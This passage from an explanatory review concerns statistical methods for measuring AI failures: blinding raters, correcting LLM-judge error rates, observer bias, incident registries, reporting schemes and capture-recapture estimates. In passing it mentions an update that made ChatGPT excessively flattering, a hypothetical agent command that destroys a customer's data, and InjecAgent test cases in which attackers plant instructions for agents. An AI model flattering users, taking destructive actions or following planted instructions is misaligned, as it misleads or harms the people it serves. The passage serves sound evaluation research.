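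The mix of failures in the log also depends on how hard he looked. Stale documentation accounts for 48 of the 118 failures, but he recorded 35 of those after running two audits on 14 October. Without those 35, stale documentation falls to 13 of 83 failures, or 16 percent, and wrong facts become the largest category at 24 percent. By comparison, the two passes' five disagreements over whether a failure was stale documentation or a wrong fact could shift stale documentation's share by only about four percentage points.

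Recurrence is even less certain. Thirty-nine failures recurred, eight did not, and the outcome for the other 71 is unknown. Among the 47 with a definite answer, 83 percent recurred, but that share is probably too high because a recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while a failure counted as not recurring only after at least seven days. The true share would be 33 percent if none of the unknown failures recurred and 93 percent if all of them did.

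### Operators who classified their own incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) had no independent rater. It covers a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Wu collected 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which the system failed while its automated checks reported no problem. In one, a bug put error messages where a nightly job expected notes, and the language model turned them into an analysis of a fictitious crisis at Hugging Face.

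Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system, wrote a post-mortem of each incident and sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error had escaped notice. Like AI companies that report on their own incidents, they were explaining the failures of a system they were responsible for. Wu reports no kappa, acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias, and estimates that reasonable observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents belong in the collection. All 22 post-mortems are public, so an outside rater could reclassify them without seeing Wu's labels, but would still depend on Wu and Claude's accounts of what went wrong.

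A person found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. Wu doesn't generalise this figure, because it comes from one system over eight weeks and its operator may be unusually attentive. The operator set aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would. If the figure means 15 of 22 incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 86 percent even if the incidents were a random sample.

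The rule for including incidents matters more than the sample size. Problems that tests caught immediately never became silent failures, so they are excluded, and tests inevitably account for almost none of the recorded discoveries. If tests had caught another 80 problems, the user's share of all discoveries would be 15 of 102, or 15 percent. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are also missing, so, as Wu notes, the observed delays of 13 hours to 60 days don't show how long the longest silent failures last.

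*From Frame-Level Recognition to Event-Level Confirmation* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) reports on 20 failures of gesture-controlled public kiosks, which the system's own developer extracted from repair records. Meng and Zhang present the counts as a description of what those records contain, not of how often failures occur in use.

### What a rater can be blind to

A rater can be blind to the source of a case, the hypothesis, the outcome or other raters' labels. Hiding the source prevents favouritism towards a particular company or model. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model checked whether titles recommended by four other models were in a catalogue, without being told which model had recommended each one. The checking model came from the same company as one of the four, but its net error was almost the same for that model's titles as for the rest.

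Hiding the hypothesis means not telling the rater which result the researcher expects, such as stale documentation being the largest category. Hiding the outcome guards against hindsight bias. A rater who knows that an agent's command destroyed a customer's data may judge the command more reckless than one who sees only the information the agent had when it acted. Yang and colleagues withheld developers' later complaints from their detector partly for this reason.

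In the catalogue study, the form on which people labelled titles showed them the language model's verdict, so their labelling was not blind. The paper acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards the model's. Measured agreement between the people and the model is therefore probably too high.

Blinding often requires editing the material. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, blanked out the relevant text, tables and graphs in reports of medical trials so that they could rate the trials for possible sources of error without knowing their results. Two of the raters worked in a different place from the rest of the team. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks with and without a fix, he gave both copies of the repository the same neutral description of the latest change, so that the agent couldn't tell from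 the change history which copy it was in.

Clues can survive such editing. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinding had clearly failed, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used only in the experimental treatment. A coder may likewise recognize a model in an AI log from its name or characteristic phrasing. Readers can't judge how likely this is unless the researchers describe their blinding method. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five did not explain how they had maintained it.

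### Correcting for a rater's errors

A blinded rater can still make mistakes, and these distort a failure rate even if the rater doesn't favor any result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are failures, and that a rater catches 95 percent of failures but wrongly flags 5 percent of sound cases. The rater flags 95 real failures and 45 of the 900 sound cases. These 140 flags give an observed failure rate of 14 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

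False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because there are more sound cases to flag by mistake. With a true rate of 1 percent, the same rater would report 5.9 percent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the standard correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives for failure rates, it is

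corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of failures the rater catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound cases the rater wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10 percent.

Researchers have to estimate both error rates from cases whose correct labels they know. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgements with experts' labels. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of peer-review comments and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Three errors in 94 is consistent with a false-positive rate from about 1 to 9 percent. If the false-positive rate of the rater in the example were that uncertain, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 5.8 to 13.8 percent.

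With fewer labels, the formula can give impossible answers. The catalogue study had only three titles for estimating one of the error rates in one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. The formula also fails if the rater flags nothing, because when the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an AI judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the rater barely separates failures from sound cases. If a rater flags 60 percent of failures and 50 percent of sound cases, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected one.

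The correction also assumes that the rater's error rates are the same for every group of cases, which may not be true of an unblinded rater. Suppose two systems both fail 10 percent of the time, and a rater who favours the first catches 75 percent of its failures but 95 percent of the second's. If the rater also marks 5 percent of each system's successes as failures, the observed failure rates are 12 and 14 percent. Correcting both rates on the assumption of 95 percent detection gives 7.8 and 10 percent, so the first system still appears more reliable even though the two are equally reliable.

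### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trials

Medical researchers have measured how much such preferences matter. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The trials included 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required subjective judgement.

For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, the odds of failure with the experimental treatment divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. At that ratio, an odds ratio of 0.80 from blinded assessors would be about 0.51 from unblinded assessors, making the treatment look much more effective.

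| Group | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |
| Total | 1,335 | 984 | −26% |

The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about both groups, but especially about patients who had received the new treatment. In the 12 trials with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients. Relabeling a median of 3 percent of patients would have removed the difference in a trial's result. A high kappa therefore doesn't rule out bias, because a few errors in the same direction can shift a result more than many that cancel out.

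Comparisons between different trials give less consistent results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies of this type and found a ratio of 1.01, or practically no effect, for subjective and objective outcomes together. Moustgaard (2020) found no evidence in 142 meta-analyses that a lack of blinding changed the results. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, effects on harm were similar in trials with and without blinded assessors, even for subjective outcomes.

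Blinded trials may differ from unblinded ones in other ways that could hide or imitate an effect of blinding. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients avoids most of this problem, so *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates such evidence as more certain. A summary of a larger update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, reports an average exaggeration of 29 percent in 66 trials, compared with 36 percent in the original 21.

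These averages can't be used to correct a failure log. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against treating their average as a correction factor. The direction of the bias could also differ, because a developer who wants a fix to look successful may overlook failures, while one writing a paper about failures may see some that aren't there.

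### Forensic examiners who do not know the answers

Error rates can be misleading even if nobody making the judgement knows the correct answer. In a forensic "black-box" study, researchers ask examiners whether pairs of bullets, fingerprints or similar items came from the same source. Only the researchers know the answer. American courts use the resulting error rates when deciding whether to admit expert testimony.

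In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2023) argue that these rates don't represent the profession. To their knowledge, every such study has relied on volunteers, usually recruited through the mailing lists of professional associations. A prominent firearms study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory also required participants to belong to a particular association and work for an accredited public laboratory in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry checked 60 firearms experts who had appeared in court cases and found that only 38.3 percent were both members of the association and publicly employed. The 60 weren't a random sample either, but the finding shows that the study's rules excluded many people who testify.

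Many volunteers also leave comparisons unanswered. In a study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a conclusion on at least one pair from different sources. Those 185 received 4,070 such pairs and reached a conclusion on 2,560, leaving 37 percent without one.

Missing answers bias an error rate if examiners skip the pairs they would have got wrong, or if examiners who make more errors also skip more pairs. There is some evidence of the second pattern in the palm-print study. Examiners employed outside the United States were 18 percent of active participants but made half of the false identifications. They were also 29 percent of those who left more than half of their pairs unanswered, compared with 19 percent of the examiners analysed. A gap at least this large would occur by chance 4.9 percent of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern,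 but two other groups with higher error rates did not. With four tests, two results near the usual 5 percent threshold are only weak evidence.

Khan and Carriquiry then simulated how large the bias could be. The firearms study had reported 20 false identifications in 2,842 decisions, an error rate of 0.7 percent. They simulated 173 examiners with 20 pairs each, made ten of them much more error-prone than the others, and kept the share of missing answers at about 17.9 percent. They varied how often a wrong answer went missing.

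| Share of wrong answers that go missing | Error rate in the answers received | Error rate in all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 4.5% | 3 to 4% |
| 87% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 3.8% |

The middle row matches the published error rate, although the simulated examiners' true rate is five times as high. In the first row, the observed error rate is higher than the true rate because only correct answers are missing.

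The simulation shows only what could have happened. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that data released later don't fit their model, since every false identification in the firearms study came from an examiner who had answered all the assigned pairs. Without any model, the published figures allow error rates from 0.6 percent, if all the missing answers were correct, to 18 percent, if all were wrong. This range assumes, as the simulation does, that the study assigned 3,460 pairs from different sources.

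To narrow that range, researchers would have to publish which pairs each examiner received, including any the examiner didn't answer. Khan and Carriquiry also recommend inviting a random sample from the associations' membership lists instead of asking for volunteers. Some would still refuse, but the researchers would at least know how many.

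## Outside contributors and the overlap between incident collections

Collections of AI failures depend on volunteers as much as forensic studies do, and one prolific volunteer can change a headline figure. *The Agent Incident Registry* measured this effect in its own data, frozen on 5 September 2026.

The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates. To qualify, an event had to involve something specific to AI agents, such as the use of tools or delegated authority, and the compilers had to retrieve a source and quote a passage from it that established what happened. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. They also excluded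 deepfakes, disputes over training data and most cases in which someone only tricked a chatbot into producing forbidden text.

One record can represent an event, an attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or a single vulnerability. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads and a single deleted database each count as one record. When criminals later exploit a published vulnerability, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of whether anyone was harmed.

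### One research site's effect on the totals

The compilers distinguish realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 percent) involved realised harm. One independent research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31 percent (81 of 261). If the site had published twice as many demonstrations, the share would have been 20 percent, even though the AI systems' behaviour would have been the same.

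The ten largest sources supplied 170 of the 336 records, and removing them raises the share to 40 percent. Treating the records as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 20 to 29 percent. When the compilers treated all records from the same site as one block, the interval widened to 15 to 38 percent, about the precision that 50 independent records would give. Both intervals describe only this set of disclosures.

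In the registry, more autonomous agents are also linked to more harm, mostly because of how the events became public.

| Agent's autonomy | Records | Share from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | Share with realised harm | Share after adjustment, all 487 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 92% | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval to act | 25 | 92% | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 69% | 24% | 34% |
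| Fully autonomous | 59 | 44% | 54% | 45% |

Researchers who disclose a vulnerability usually do so before anyone gets hurt. In the whole registry, only five of the 285 records from disclosures and demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. The steep rise disappears in the last column of the table, which adjusts every group to the same mix of disclosure routes. The adjusted figures are rough because some of the underlying cells contain only one or two records.

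The compilers decline to infer failure rates from the counts because the counts depend on the mix of disclosure routes and have no denominator. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected.

They use the registry instead to look for gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a widely used type of test for agents, has 1,054 cases, and in every one an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. The registry has 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. However unrepresentative these records are, they show that an agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still be prone to failures that have already happened.

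### What outside contributors can reach

Outside contributors can widen a collection's reach. A security researcher, for instance, may spend weeks attacking a product that the research team has never used. But that researcher has professional reasons to publish a clever attack and little reason to publish a dull malfunction. Weighting by number of contacts can't correct for this bias.

Outsiders may also rely on the same sources as the team. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and by the time Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named people had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the other 934. The database's correspondence with contributors indicates that most of them read an article about an incident and submit it, so open submission seldom adds cases that the news has missed. Some contributors do actively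 search for incidents, including in foreign languages with translation software.

### Pooling reports about a single system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes asking people directly about their own experiences. Each reporting scheme would cover one AI system and everyone it affects. A scheme for a bank's loan algorithm would cover all the applicants, and one for software that writes up medical appointments could cover the clinicians who use it.

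The scheme's administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a charity or government agency. A developer can fix a problem quickly but can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports and may struggle to find lasting funding.

Limiting a reporting scheme to one system makes it easier to find a denominator. A bank, for example, knows how many people applied for loans. Dai and colleagues take the US reporting system for vaccine side effects as a model. Officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate them. Doctors' individual case reports suggested that heart inflammation was common after COVID-19 vaccination, but only later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated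 in younger men.

Pooling can be as simple as sorting written complaints into clusters, or it can involve a formal test. Suppose one group makes up 20 percent of loan applicants but 40 percent of those who report discrimination. If everyone who is harmed is equally likely to report it, the group's rate of harm is 2.7 times that of other applicants. If its members might be up to twice as likely to report harm, the ratio could be as low as 1.3. If they might be up to three times as likely, it could be as low as 0.9, and the reports would no longer show that the group is worse off. The method that Dai and colleagues describe for loans requires the administrator to commit to a limit on how much reporting can vary.

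Reports keep arriving, so the administrator also has to test them repeatedly. With the usual 5 percent threshold, 20 independent tests would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm if the algorithm were fair. The loan method uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such reports are "one-sided" by design, because people write in when they think something has gone wrong. The reports may also be too noisy to use, and people may manipulate the scheme with fake reports, much as crowds flood a product they dislike with bad reviews. Suppose a fair algorithm draws 100 genuine reports, 20 of them from a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants. Adding 34 fake reports in that group's name would double its share of reports to about 40 percent.

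The proposal offers several possible remedies without choosing one. An administrator could assume a limit on differences in reporting, verify some reports, or pay for those that turn out to be true. Verification could expose many of the 34 fakes, but it would not bring in reports from people who found the form too burdensome or had never heard of it. Dai and colleagues argue that only a working scheme can show how serious these problems are, and they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

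Dai and colleagues describe an informal precedent. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. The flaw seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots. Reddit posts about people who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation led to no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Reddit presents such posts as individual stories, though they note that the problem was harder to fix.

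### Duplicates in merged collections

Researchers can also cover more cases by combining collections, but the same failure may then appear more than once. Wang and colleagues started with 2,249 records from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They checked for duplicates only among the 979 records that their search for agent incidents had selected, and removed 29, leaving 950. The number of duplicates among all 3,754 records is therefore unknown.

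The two databases may overlap far more than the 29 duplicates suggest. The researchers could find a duplicate only if the search selected both entries and they recognised the match from the titles and descriptions. In a smaller comparison, they took 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, and found six in both. Those six are a fifth of the 30 distinct incidents, while the 29 duplicates are 3 percent of the 950.

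*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives even less information about overlap. Of its 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 come from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers excluded duplicates but don't report how many, so readers can't tell how much the three sources overlap.

The European register ai-incidents.eu launched with 25,824 records merged from seven collections, including the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. The Austrian newspaper Heute cautions that several records may describe the same event. If each event had two records on average, the register would cover about 12,900 events. City Update, the company behind the register, develops AI products for businesses. It also offers a form for confidential reports, which could bring in failures that the press never covered.

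When compilers merge records, they can mistakenly combine two separate events or fail to notice that two records describe the same one. The first error is easier to check for. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from 128 sources, using a scoring system for part of the matching. The compilers checked a random sample of 60 pairs that this system had merged, and all 60 were correct, so the rate of wrong merges is probably below 6 percent. They have no estimate of how many duplicates remain unmerged, because that would require searching among records that nobody has linked.

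### Estimating the total from the overlap

Duplicates inflate a total, but they also allow the use of capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases both lists missed. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list contains 60 failures, another contains 50, and 20 are on both. The first list therefore includes 20 of the 50 failures on the second, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all failures, its 60 cases imply a total of 150. In general,

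estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both lists

The two lists contain 90 distinct failures between them, so an estimated 60 are on neither. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total is roughly 109 to 186.

The calculation requires that every failure has some chance of entering each list, and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Researchers also have to match the records correctly. If they recognised only 10 of the 20 shared cases, the estimate would double to 300.

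The estimated number of incidents depends heavily on how records are matched between the two databases. The 29 duplicates among the records that Wang and colleagues selected would imply more than 7,000 agent incidents in total, nearly twice the number of all records in the two databases. If a fifth of the distinct incidents had been in both, as in the comparison of titles, the estimate would be about 1,300. Wang and colleagues made neither calculation, and neither estimate would be very reliable, because both databases draw mainly on the news.

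### Why two news-based lists miss the same failures

Suppose 300 failures occurred but only 100 were newsworthy. Two lists that both draw on news reports contain 60 and 50 of those 100. If the compilers choose independently from the news, the lists will share about 30 cases, since the first contains 60 percent of the newsworthy failures. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of newsworthy failures but leaves out the other 200.

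The confidence interval would not show the problem. It would run from about 84 to 115, which is narrower than in the previous example because a larger overlap makes the estimate look more precise. Adding a third list drawn from the news would not help either. Statistical models can use three or more lists to allow for some dependence between them, but the data contain no information about failures that could never enter any of the lists.

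Richards and colleagues describe both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as drawing mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think the OECD monitor's sources probably overlap substantially with those of the AI Incident Database. A large overlap between any two of these collections could therefore mean that they have found most of the AI failures the press covered, even if the press covered few of them.

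Lists that specialise in different things cause the opposite error. Suppose the 300 failures are half chatbot failures and half robot failures. One list has 55 chatbot cases and five robot cases, and the other has five chatbot and 45 robot cases. On average they would share only 3.3 cases, and the formula would give a total of 900. Researchers could correct this by estimating chatbot and robot failures separately, though with only one or two shared cases of each kind, the results would be very uncertain. Separating newsworthy failures from the rest would not correct the estimate in the earlier example, because neither list contains any failures that were not newsworthy.

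### Attempts to use the method

There appears to be no published capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on the method but don't apply it. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports 115 duplicates but warns that they can't show how many events went undisclosed or undiscovered, because its sources overlap and are not random samples.

The nearest application is in *Context Engineering* (2026), which covers errors in AI-assisted work rather than incidents. One of its two lists was empty and the other had 12 errors. Because the lists shared no cases, the standard formula would divide by zero. A corrected version gave an estimated total of 12, but this only repeats the length of the second list and is not evidence that there were no other errors.

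*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* describes a plan, later abandoned, to make a capture-recapture estimate by comparing the corpus with two global compilations of air accidents. Both compilations were already sources for the corpus, so the overlap would have shown only that cases had been copied. The paper adds that modelling the dependence can't solve this, because one list contains the other. Comparing *The Agent Incident Registry* with the AI Incident Database would raise a similar difficulty, since the registry's compilers searched incident databases for candidates.

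### Lists that would be more independent

A more useful second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on news coverage. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Researchers could look up each of these crashes in the AI Incident Database. If they found 50 of the 1,021 from 2025, the database would contain about 5 percent of that year's reported crashes.

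Using the same two lists to estimate unreported crashes would be harder. Serious crashes are more likely both to reach the regulator and to make the news, so the estimate would probably be too low. The regulator also warns that more than one company may report the same crash, so researchers would first have to remove duplicates from the official list.

Confidential reports are another possible source. In April 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report, the non-profit MITRE launched a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. But outsiders can't match confidential records with public ones, so MITRE or another trusted body would have to do it. Companies may also prefer to use the site for incidents they have kept out of the press. The confidential and public lists would then share unusually few cases, and the formula would overestimate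 the total.

A random sample of sessions can remove the dependence between lists by design. Suppose reviewers read a random sixth of all sessions and find 50 of the 300 failures, while users report 60. Because the sessions were chosen at random, a failure that a user reported is just as likely to be in the sample as one that nobody reported. About 10 failures will be on both lists, and 60 × 50 / 10 gives the correct total of 300, with a confidence interval of roughly 150 to 410. The reviewers could also get 300 by multiplying their 50 failures by six. The overlap adds an estimate of the reporting probability, which is 20 percent because users reported 10 of the 50 failures in the sample.
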